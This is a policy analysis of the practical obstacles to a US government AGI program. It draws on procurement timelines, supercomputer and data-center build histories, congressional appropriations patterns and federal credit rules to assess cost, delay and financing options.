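The Sentinel missile program is a useful warning because much of its trouble came from construction rather than the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse its old silos, but now intends to build new ones and may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The program's cost estimate rose by 81%, to $140.9 billion (Breaking Defense, 2025). GAO found that software is also behind schedule and that the first flight has slipped about four years, to March 2028 (Military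 Times, 2026). The Air Force still hopes to fly in 2027 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*). In September, two years after the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the program restructured, the Air Force had no new cost estimate ready (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*).

Smaller projects show that delays aren't inevitable. NASA launched IMAP, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, in September 2025, three months early and with $22 million of its development money unspent.

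Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, is the best example of government moving fast on a large scale. It started in May 2020, and regulators authorized two vaccines that December. The government backed several companies at once and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so factories could start production during the trials. The program missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, with only about 64 million released by the end of that month.

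Warp Speed bought a product from companies that already had laboratories, factories and years of relevant research. A state AGI program could copy this by hiring Anthropic or OpenAI. A new government laboratory would start with none of these, and its schedule and cost would probably be more like those of the National Ignition Facility.

### Supercomputers

The Energy Department's supercomputers are the closest match to an AI data center. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, were the first two American machines to pass 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second.

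| | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2019 | 2015, replaced in 2019 |
| Chip supplier | AMD | Intel |
| Price | About $600 million | $200 million, then $500 million |
| Planned delivery | 2021 | 2018, then 2021 |
| Hardware installed | Late 2021 | June 2023 |
| Open to all users | April 2023 | January 2025 |

The Frontier supercomputer arrived roughly on time, though it needed well over a year of testing and repairs before it was fully open. Aurora arrived nearly seven years later than its first contract required. After Intel abandoned the chip it had promised, the department agreed to a much larger machine with a different chip, which Intel was also late to deliver. Because the contract fixed the price, the government's price stayed at $500 million and Intel took a $300 million charge, but the fixed price didn't ensure that the computer arrived on time.

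Both machines are small by AI standards. At the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, Frontier has the computing power of about 15,000 H100s, less than 1% of what a gigawatt of Rubin chips would provide. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a government computing center for Microsoft, writes that 50 megawatts "sounds big to the government, but it's not for industry." He also argues that a late scientific computer does little harm because researchers can wait another six to twelve months, while AI companies win or lose fortunes in a few months. He has worked for the industry he praises, but the dates in the table support him.

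The department has since tried a quicker method. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. Lux, planned for early 2026, would use chips AMD was already selling, so it needed only about six months. Discovery, planned for 2028, would wait for a newer design. The department also announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build two machines at Argonne, one with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and another, Solstice, with 100,000.

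Solstice would have the computing power of roughly 250,000 H100s, more than fifteen times that of Frontier but only about an eighth of that of a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Under these partnerships, the companies supply much of the equipment and money and share the computing time. This gets machines running sooner, but the government can't use all of their capacity for its own training runs.

### How a federal purchase works

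A normal competitive purchase goes roughly as follows.

1. The agency defines what it needs, estimates the price and confirms that it has the money.
2. It studies what companies can offer and publishes a notice, normally at least 15 days before it invites bids.
3. Companies get at least 30 days to bid, and usually longer for anything complicated.
4. Officials score the bids, negotiate with the leading bidders and ask for final offers. This often takes months.
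5. The agency chooses a winner and explains its decision to the losers.
6. A loser can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. If the loser files quickly enough, work usually stops in the meantime. It can also sue in federal court, where there is no deadline.

Large Energy Department construction projects also pass through five formal decisions, from confirming the need to accepting the finished building. In March 2025 the energy secretary ordered simpler approval for projects of up to $300 million and fewer independent reviews for those of up to $1 billion. A year later the changes were on hold, according to GAO. They would have done little for a $40 billion site, which is far above both limits.

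The law lets an agency skip full competition if only one company can do the work, if waiting would cause serious harm, or if open bidding would endanger national security. The agency has to justify the decision in writing, and contracts based on urgency usually can't last more than a year. A priority rating under the Defense Production Act doesn't replace these requirements.

Agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The Pentagon uses them mainly for prototypes. If it chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to production without another competition. In 2025 it used such agreements to hire OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for up to $200 million each. A government AGI program would need an agreement hundreds of times larger, and Congress would probably want a say in it. Even so, this looks like the best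 route for a program that must start quickly, because it could cut contracting from more than a year to a few months.

The Pentagon's JEDI contract shows how badly normal government procurement can go. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a single company to provide cloud computing worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Oracle challenged the bidding rules before the Pentagon chose a winner. Microsoft won in October 2019, and Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump had improperly influenced the choice. A judge stopped the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, almost four and a half years after asking for bids.

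Splitting the work from the start might have avoided most of that delay, since companies with a share of a contract have less reason to sue. An AGI program could divide its chip and construction orders this way, but training a single model would be harder to divide.

### Colossus and the cost of delay

xAI built the first stage of Colossus, its AI data center in Memphis, in 122 days. It had about 100,000 Nvidia chips and was the largest AI supercomputer of its time. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a project of that size at one to two years. GAO's deadline for deciding a single protest is only three weeks shorter than xAI's entire construction time.

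The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's advantage. The company moved into an empty factory, and the 122 days don't include the time it took Nvidia's suppliers to make the chips. It also ran gas turbines before it had air permits for them, which caused a long dispute with local residents. A federal program could also buy an empty factory, but opponents could sue it more easily than they could sue xAI.

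Very large sites take longer to build, whoever builds them. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for a $10 billion to $30 billion investment, plus about a year for every tenfold increase in computing capacity. It thinks enough money and political will could shorten these times, but it has little evidence on by how much.

Delay costs an AI program far more than it costs a telescope, for two reasons. One is that chips keep improving. If computing per dollar rises 30% a year and the government fixes its choice of hardware two years before delivery, it gets

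1 / (1.3 × 1.3) = 1 / 1.69 ≈ 59%

of what the same money would buy on delivery day. About $27 billion of a gigawatt's price goes on computing hardware, so the loss would be around $11 billion. The other reason is that competitors keep training larger models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the run the program has to match becomes 16 times larger over the same two years.

| Time between choosing hardware and using it | Computing per dollar, compared with buying at the end | Growth in the largest training run |
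|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 92% | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 77% | 4 times |
| 2 years | 59% | 16 times |
| 4 years | 35% | 256 times |

The top row is about Colossus's construction time, and the bottom row is about how long Frontier took from contract to full service. (Frontier's buyers chose a chip that AMD hadn't finished designing, which avoided most of the loss in the middle column. Aurora's buyers made the same kind of bet and lost.)

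Better chips offset only part of the growth in training runs. A run of the same length with sixteen times the computation would cost about 9.5 times as much on hardware that gives 1.69 times as much computation per dollar. Fourfold growth may be too low an estimate, since Epoch AI's article on lead times uses fivefold. Epoch AI also expected longer construction times to slow the companies down, which would leave a late program less far behind, but the companies haven't slowed down so far.

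The government could avoid most of the loss on hardware by building first and choosing chips last. Grist reports a similar effect in solar, where plants that ran late tended to cost less, probably because panel prices were falling so quickly. An AGI program could contract for a total amount of computing power and let the supplier deliver its newest chips. It would still have to decide on power and cooling early, and leave room for racks that draw more electricity than today's.

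## Would Congress pay, and keep paying?

A program that chose its chips late would need money available as soon as it was ready to order, but Congress approves most funding one year at a time, and usually late.

### From request to payment

The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to double the productivity of American science with AI, is one of the largest federal AI programs, though it isn't meant to build AGI. Its latest budget request shows how the federal budget process works.

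President Trump sent Congress his fiscal 2027 budget on April 3, 2026, about two months after the legal deadline. It requested $1.2 billion for a new office to run Genesis. Congress must appropriate that money, since an authorization can only permit a program and name a spending level. The House appropriations committee approved its bill on April 22 with no money for the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The Senate appropriations committee published its draft in November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The draft would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a bill, which will normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

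Once a bill passes, the White House budget office releases the money in installments, the agency commits it by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays as the goods arrive. Money can get stuck during these steps too. By mid-April 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had awarded only 613 grants, about a fifth of the usual number, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). A year earlier Congress had given the foundation $234 million for construction and labeled it emergency spending, but Trump cancelled the money on the grounds that there was no emergency.

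When Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) notes that these stopgaps typically prohibit new activities. A program that had $160 billion one year and needed $720 billion the next would get about $53 billion from a four-month stopgap, instead of $240 billion. Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap, but somebody has to negotiate each one.

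If Congress doesn't pass even a stopgap funding bill, much of the government shuts down. The shutdown in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days, the longest in US history up to then, according to the American Ceramic Society. A gigawatt site would cost $8.5 billion a year, so leaving it idle for that long would waste about $1 billion. The government could probably keep a national security site open, especially if it still had unspent money from earlier years.

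### Money for more than one year

Federal law generally bars agencies from signing contracts for more than Congress has appropriated, so a program would need about $500 billion up front to order 12 gigawatts at once. It could split the order into yearly lots, but suppliers would have no guarantee that Congress would pay for the later ones. Congress has several ways to address this problem.

An advance appropriation is money voted now that becomes available in a later year. Congress funded much of the 2021 infrastructure law this way. It protects a program from late budgets, but Congress can still cancel or redirect the money. Only money that an agency has already committed is fairly safe. Trump's fiscal 2027 request would cancel $15.2 billion of the infrastructure money and transfer another $4.7 billion, including the $1.2 billion for Genesis.

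Multi-year contracts are common for submarines and aircraft. Congress approves several years of purchases together, and the government pays a penalty if it stops early. These contracts normally require a stable design. Chips change every year, so that requirement would be hard to meet unless the contract were for a total amount of computing power. *Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget* (Moore and Webre, 1991), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that multi-year funding had worked better for buying weapons than for developing technology. This suggests that it should suit chips and power equipment better than research.

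The most powerful tool is reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority. It can supply mandatory money, which doesn't depend on the yearly appropriations bills. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the nuclear weapons agency $3.9 billion to use through fiscal 2029, including $115 million for AI. But the same law took back uncommitted money from Democrats' 2022 climate law, which had also passed through reconciliation. A public AGI program funded this way should therefore commit its money through contracts before the other party wins control.

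### What happened to the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funded chip factories directly but only authorized larger budgets for science, so the research agencies still had to ask Congress for the money every year. The act appropriated $39 billion for factory subsidies, $19 billion of it immediately and $5 billion in each of the next four years. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $30 billion.

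| Fiscal year | NSF authorized ($ billion) | NSF received | Shortfall | Office of Science authorized ($ billion) | Office of Science received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 17% | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 42% | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 46% | 10.1 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 51% | Over 10 | 8.4 | About a fifth |
| 2027, House bills | 18.9 | 7.0 | 63% | Nearly 11 | 8.5 | About a fifth |

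(The NSF figure for 2023 includes $1 billion of supplemental money, and the one for 2025 includes the $234 million that Trump cancelled.)

The Congressional Research Service is the source for most of the NSF column. The 2026 figure applies the 3.4% cut reported in e-mc2.gr's *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*, and the 2027 figure applies the 20% cut that House appropriators backed, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase instead. For the Energy Department's Office of Science, the 2023 shortfall comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, and the 2025 authorization is consistent with the gap in its *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. The Senate Appropriations Committee gives the 2026 figure and the House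 Appropriations Committee the one for 2027. (The Congressional Research Service counts only $8.25 billion for 2026, probably because it leaves out money carried over from earlier years.)

Over the first four years, NSF received about $37 billion of the $62 billion Congress had authorized. Similarly, in 2007 it received $5.9 billion of the $9.8 billion that a 2002 law had authorized for that year.

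Congress funds nuclear weapons more reliably than science. The Congressional Research Service notes that nuclear weapons appropriations typically match the amounts in the annual defense authorization act. Funding for a state AGI program would therefore probably be safer in the defense budget than in the science budget, even if the same national laboratories did the work.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a 54-mile underground ring south of Dallas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion, before inflation. About half the states competed to host it, and many of their representatives lost interest after Texas won in 1988.

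The cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider rose to $5.9 billion in 1989 and about $8.25 billion in 1991, partly because physicists decided that the ring needed wider magnets and a more powerful machine to feed it. Moore and Webre put the likely cost at $8 billion to $12 billion. The government had hoped for $1.7 billion from other countries but got very little. In 1993 President Clinton proposed spreading construction over more years to reduce the annual cost, which pushed the total past $10 billion.

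Other scientists worried about their own budgets. Moore and Webre calculated that if Congress froze spending on general science and space while fully funding its three largest projects, other work in that part of the budget would get 45% less than the administration planned.

The House voted 232–181 to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House again voted to end it, 280–150, a day after the space station had survived by a single vote. The Senate again voted to continue it, 57–42, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $640 million for the next year. The House rejected that deal 282–143 in October, and the Senate gave in. The $640 million went toward shutting the project down. By then the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

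The Super Collider took less than 0.04% of federal spending in its last full year. An AGI program costing $70 billion to $170 billion a year would take 1% to 2%, making it much more tempting to cut. It would also be easier to cancel, because the government could sell or rent out its chips, whereas the Super Collider's partly dug tunnel was worth almost nothing.

Local jobs might not do much to protect an AGI program's funding. The F-35 fighter has suppliers in most states, which gives many members of Congress a reason to support it. Most of an AGI program's money, however, would go to hardware, much of it made abroad. Spreading the data centers over several states would help, although many people don't want one nearby.

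### Secrecy and early enthusiasm

The Manhattan Project avoided these fights because very few members of Congress knew about it. President Roosevelt first paid for it from emergency funds, and the War Department later hid the money in general Army accounts. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues briefed three House leaders, who got the funding approved without explaining it to other members. Senate leaders had a similar briefing that June.

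The government couldn't keep a modern program secret on that scale. Congress funds classified work, but all American intelligence agencies together cost only about $100 billion a year, and the appropriations committees see the details. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a gigawatt data center, and Nvidia's shareholders would notice orders worth tens of billions of dollars.

Apollo is the better model for a public program. Congress nearly doubled NASA's budget within a few months of Kennedy's speech in May 1961, and doubled it again the next year. Yet in a Gallup poll in spring 1961, 58% of Americans opposed spending $40 billion to reach the Moon and only 33% supported it. By 1963 Congress was already cutting NASA's requests, and Kennedy was suggesting a joint mission with the Soviet Union. Apollo survived partly because its largest costs came early, whereas an AGI program's would come after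 the initial enthusiasm had faded.

### What Congress pays for AI now

| Program | Amount ($ million) | Data center capacity it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis office, requested for 2027 | 1,200 | 30 megawatts |
| Genesis, Senate draft for 2027 | Up to 468 | 12 megawatts |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, committee proposals for 2026 | 25–30 | Under 1 megawatt |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | About 15 | Under half a megawatt |

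(The last column assumes $40 billion per gigawatt.)

A $70 billion program would cost about 150 times the Senate's limit for Genesis, whose director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding." About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have offered $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy awarded $159 million in October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) says those awards brought the first-year total to 297 projects. Spreading the money this thinly may win support in many districts, but it's the opposite of putting every chip into one training run.

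AGU (2026) reports that the House committee supports Genesis in principle but has asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure. Genesis also has the same problem with other scientists that the Super Collider had. Trump's request would cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, according to the House Science Committee. That is nearly as much as the new office would gain. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil disputes reports that he is diverting research funds to Genesis.

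The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing, is still a pilot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the government. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it, but the administration requested only $27 million for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would get about $850 million.

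### Deficits, parties and voters

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of about $1.9 trillion for the year, nearly 6% of GDP. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider, the deficit was about 4% of GDP. A $170 billion program paid for by borrowing would increase today's deficit by about 9%. But deficits don't stop a majority from paying for something it badly wants. The 2025 reconciliation law will add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, by the budget office's estimate.

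Both parties support public AI research more readily than they fund it. In 2021 a national commission set a target of $32 billion a year, and in 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators endorsed it. The Special Competitive Studies Project put actual spending that year at about $3 billion. The Trump administration wants private companies to lead and has repeatedly proposed deep cuts to science. Democrats have defended the science agencies, but some, along with the independent senator Bernie Sanders, want to slow data center construction. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. Public control of AI therefore has some support in both parties, but largely from people who fear the technology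 and might not vote to build it faster.

Voters are wary too. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and only a tenth were more excited than concerned, with little difference between the parties. Apollo also had weak public support, so voters' wariness need not stop an AGI program if leaders of both parties agree, though today they don't.

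### After a shock

A security crisis could change this quickly, since Congress has moved fast in past emergencies. For example, China might release a model clearly ahead of any American one, or an AI-assisted cyberattack might shut down a power grid.

| Event | Money | Time until it became law |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $40 billion | One week |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Up to $700 billion | Two weeks after the Treasury's request |
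| COVID-19, 2020 | About $2 trillion | Two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | $13.6 billion | Under three weeks |
| Further aid for Ukraine | About $61 billion | Six months after the request of October 2023 |
| Semiconductor subsidies | $39 billion | 19 months after Congress authorized them |

Congress could plausibly approve a first $100 billion or more within a month of a bad enough shock, even though it has just refused $1.2 billion for Genesis. Getting the next installment would be harder. Support for Ukraine fell as the war went on, and a later funding request took months to pass. Supporters of an AGI program would therefore do best to ask for several years of money in the first bill.

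A shock might also turn Congress against the program. If an American AI system caused the disaster, many members would want to restrict frontier AI rather than pay for more of it.

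## Could the program be financed outside the annual budget?

Instead of buying everything it wants built, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their bank loans, buy their shares, sign leases, offer tax credits or ask allies to invest. For a loan, Congress appropriates only what the government expects to lose, so a $500 billion program could appear to cost $25 billion, even though someone would still have to repay the other $475 billion.

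### How the budget records a loan

Until 1990 the budget recorded each loan's cash flows in the year they occurred. A $100 million loan looked as expensive in its first year as a $100 million grant, while a guarantee looked free until the borrower defaulted. In 1967 a presidential commission had asked for budgets that showed the benefit to the borrower over the life of a loan, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Budgeting and the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990*.

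The 1990 act makes agencies estimate the credit subsidy cost, which is the government's expected lifetime loss on a loan or guarantee, in today's dollars. Congress has to appropriate that amount before the agency can lend. The Treasury borrows the rest, which adds to the federal debt but not to the deficit, because the government expects the money back. Dividing the cost by the size of the loan gives the subsidy rate. For $100 billion of loans, enough to build 2.5 gigawatts, the split is:

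| Subsidy rate | Congress appropriates ($ billion) | The Treasury supplies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |

If losses are larger than expected, the difference is funded automatically by law. A program with an official rate of 5% and a true rate of 20% would cost taxpayers another $15 billion without another vote.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Credit Supplement* (2026) lists the official rates. A negative rate means the government expects to make money.

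| Program | Typical borrower | Rate for 2026 | Rate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, Section 1706 | Electric utilities | −3.9% | 0% |
| Energy Department, Section 1703 | Developers of new energy technology | 0% | 3.3% |
| CHIPS Act loans | Chip manufacturers | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital | Suppliers of critical technology | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Utilities are safe borrowers because regulators let them charge their customers for new plants. The Office of Strategic Capital takes more risk, and the Pentagon's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Program* (2026) warns that loans to many of the growing companies the office wants to reach will need interest rates above 10%. An AI developer that borrowed to buy chips would probably be in this riskier group.

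### Why chips make poor collateral

Ignoring interest and fees, the subsidy rate is roughly the chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan that the government can't recover. Suppose a quarter of borrowers default before repaying any principal. If the government can recover 80% of each loan by selling the borrower's power plant, the subsidy rate is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. If it recovers only 20%, the rate is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.

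Chips are close to the second case. A three-year-old chip with a five-year life has two-fifths of its life left, and a new chip gives about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar. The old chip is therefore worth about 18% of its original price (0.4 / 2.2). Doubling the chance of default would double the subsidy rate to about 40%.

Faster repayment greatly lowers the subsidy rate. If the borrower repays a fifth of the loan each year, then after three years it owes 40% of the original loan, and the chips are worth 18% of it. If the borrower defaults at that point, the government loses 22% of the original loan, and the subsidy rate falls to about 5.5%. But the borrower needs a large income from the first year.

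This calculation still overstates the value of chips as collateral, because AI companies would most likely default during a slump, when many of them would be selling used hardware at once. The official method mostly leaves out this risk, since it discounts future payments at the interest rate on safe Treasury bonds. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* also calculates a "fair-value" cost, which includes what private investors would charge for the risk of a bad economy. For federal commercial loans in 2027, the average cost is 0.1% of the amount lent under the official method and 8.4% under the fair-value method.

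For loans secured by AI chips, fair value is a better guide than the official method. Defenders of the official method point out that the Treasury can borrow cheaply and wait out a slump, so fair value includes a charge that the government never pays. But losses on these loans would come just as tax receipts fell, and the chips would lose value while the government waited.

Official rates also depend on the administration's own forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office reports that the projected rate for Section 1703 fell by 10.7 percentage points between its January estimates for 2026 and its estimates for 2027, mainly because of lower assumed losses from defaults. On $100 billion of loans, a revision that large would cut the required appropriation by $10.7 billion. This gives a president who wants an AGI program an incentive to assume that few borrowers will default.

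### Shares, leases, tax credits and public corporations

Buying shares takes much more budget authority than making loans, because federal budget rules count the expected returns on loans but not on shares. When the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests mainly abroad, buys part of a company, the budget records an immediate and total loss, according to the Center for Global Development's *DFC Reauthorization*. Buying $10 billion of shares therefore takes $10 billion of budget authority, even if the government later sells them at a profit. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposal to count the expected returns on shares too. Congress instead authorized a $5 billion revolving fund that can reinvest its earnings, but Congress still has to appropriate the initial money.

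An agency can spread the cost of a leased data center over annual budgets only if the lease counts as a true rental. Budget rules treat a lease as a purchase, which requires nearly all the money at the start, if it covers more than 75% of the asset's useful life or if the asset is built for a special government purpose. For chips that last five years, the limit is 45 months. A high-security AGI site might well be treated as a purchase under the second test, however short its lease. If the agency instead makes a long-term commitment to buy computing, it generally needs money in hand for whatever it can't cancel.

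Tax credits need no yearly appropriation once Congress enacts them, and their cost appears as lower tax revenue. But they benefit private owners, and a government laboratory pays no income tax that a credit could reduce.

A government corporation can sell bonds and repay them from its own income, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does with electricity sales. Congress could set one up for AI, but bond buyers would want to know what it would sell to repay them.

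### Ceilings, commitments and payments

| Source | Ceiling or pledge ($ billion) | Agreed so far ($ billion) | What the agreed sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department loan office | Over 250 | At least 38 | Loans to utilities, which usually draw the money over several years |
| DFC | 205 | 43 | All its outstanding exposure in September 2025 |
| Office of Strategic Capital | Over 210 | 6 | Permission to make 11 loans |
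| Government stake in Intel | 8.9 | 8.9 | $5.7 billion paid in August 2025, the rest due as Intel does military work |
| Japan's investment pledge | 550 | 33 | Gas plants in Ohio, not yet built |

(The last row counts only the Portsmouth plants, so the total for Japan may be higher.)

The Energy Department's loan office is the most useful of these for an AGI program. The department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) puts the office's utility loans at $30 billion by July, including $26.5 billion for Southern Company to build or upgrade more than 16 gigawatts of firm power. The office has since lent up to $3.26 billion for Texas transmission lines that will serve data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy Department finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*. The department's *Learn more about Loans* lists a further $5.1 billion package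 for Alliant Energy, a utility in Iowa and Wisconsin.

The federal development finance agency, DFC, has a very large new financing limit but could do little for a program in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC)* (2025) says the agency committed only $3.6 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $12.1 billion a year earlier. DFC can put at most about $5 billion into any one entity, and approval can take more than a year.

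The Office of Strategic Capital can lend much less in practice than its ceiling allows. Its director, David Lorch, says its lending authority has grown from $984 million to "over $210 billion", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026) attributes most of this to the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided $1.5 billion to subsidize up to $200 billion of loans, an implied subsidy rate of 0.75%. At the office's actual subsidy rate of 10%, that money supports only about $15 billion of loans. It would support more if the loans were safer, and OpenOMB's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Loan Financing Account* shows that the office expects to earn a little on some of its first 11 loans.

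The administration has asked for another $20 billion, which at 10% would support about $200 billion of loans. The money depends on a new reconciliation bill, and the Office of Management and Budget expects the office to make only $40 billion of those loans in 2027.

The Intel stake needed no new money from Congress, because the government exchanged unpaid subsidies for about 10% of the company. The government didn't get a board seat, so the deal is a poor model for a program that has to control when training starts and stops.

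Japan's money doesn't enter the American budget. The president chooses the projects, and Japanese state lenders provide most of the finance through loans and guarantees. Japan takes half the cash flow until it has recovered its money and a tenth afterwards, so these projects need customers too.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund. Norway built its fund from oil revenue, whereas the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow what it invested. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a fund that would take 2.5% of large companies' value each year in shares. He wanted to distribute the proceeds to citizens, so the fund wouldn't have paid for a state program.

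### The dispute over an OpenAI backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government guarantee could lower the cost of financing chips and data centers and let companies borrow more per dollar of their own money. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she linked the idea to uncertainty about how long AI data centers last, which also raises the subsidy rate.

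She soon said that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). But Common Dreams quotes him calling the government the "insurer of last resort" for anything that gets big enough. Later that month Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the administration in a letter for assurances that it wouldn't use taxpayers' money to unduly prop up AI companies.

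TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's lobbying for government-backed data center loans contradicts Sam Altman's public denial* (2025) contrasts Altman's denial with a letter in which OpenAI argued that federal loan guarantees would lower the cost of capital and bring in private money. The letter also proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers, which could be worth more than a guarantee. If the credit covered everything in a $40 billion site, the owner would get $14 billion. A guarantee on 80% of the same site's cost, at a 10% subsidy rate, would be worth $3.2 billion.

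Altman's alternative was for the government to build and own a "national reserve of computing power" and offer guarantees for chip factories, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO floats federal backstop for AI infrastructure, sparking immediate controversy* (2025). Such a reserve could house a state AGI program, but Congress would have to appropriate its full cost.

Federal credit for AI infrastructure came up again in September 2026, when the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a cloud company that works with Google and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026). The loan would fund American factories for data center parts, not a data center itself.

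### Would lenders impose discipline?

Supporters of these tools can point out that the three lending ceilings in the table total more than $650 billion. They can also argue that private owners watch costs more closely than agencies do because the owners' own money is at risk. The White House (2026) notes that the Energy Department can guarantee at most 80% of a project's cost under its main program, so someone else has to fund the rest.

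This discipline weakens if the owners expect a rescue. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that Congress created to support mortgages, had no formal federal guarantee when they neared collapse in 2008. The Treasury still promised them up to $445.5 billion, and no budget before 2008 had shown a liability of that size. It had put in $191.5 billion by the end of 2025 and has received $301 billion in dividends, more than it put in. An AI company that held the country's most advanced model would have at least as strong a claim to a rescue.

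Large loans also invite favoritism. *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reports that the Office of Strategic Capital may lend $15 billion to Hadrian, which builds automated factories for weapons parts and recently received a major investment from Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm. According to *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026), the Pentagon disputes the figure and says the talks are at an early stage, while Hadrian says the money would go to a group of manufacturers. The largest of the office's first 11 loans was $1.4 billion. An AGI program would need much bigger loans, and only a few companies could plausibly receive them.

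Outsiders can't easily check such deals. The office reports to Congress every year on its loans but doesn't have to publish the report. The Congressional Research Service finds that DFC releases less information than it used to.

Credit also does not protect a program from a change of president. The Department of Energy says it is restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of the $104 billion in loans and commitments made under President Biden, and that it has cancelled or is cancelling about $30 billion. The authority for both Section 1706 loans and the Pentagon's loans expires in autumn 2028, about when a program starting now might bring its first gigawatt of capacity online.

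### An infrastructure bank for AGI

The Special Competitive Studies Project wants a national infrastructure bank to offer low-interest loans, guarantees and equity for large AGI projects. It suggests the Export-Import Bank, DFC or a sovereign wealth fund as models. The Export-Import Bank's authority expires on December 31, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

Its proposal doesn't specify how much capital the bank would have or how borrowers would repay it. Low-interest loans are expensive under the 1990 act. On a five-year loan repaid in equal installments, each percentage point of interest below the Treasury's own rate adds nearly 3 points to the subsidy rate. The bank would probably need full funding for any shares it bought. A new bank would also take time to set up, and the Energy Department can already lend for power plants and transmission lines.

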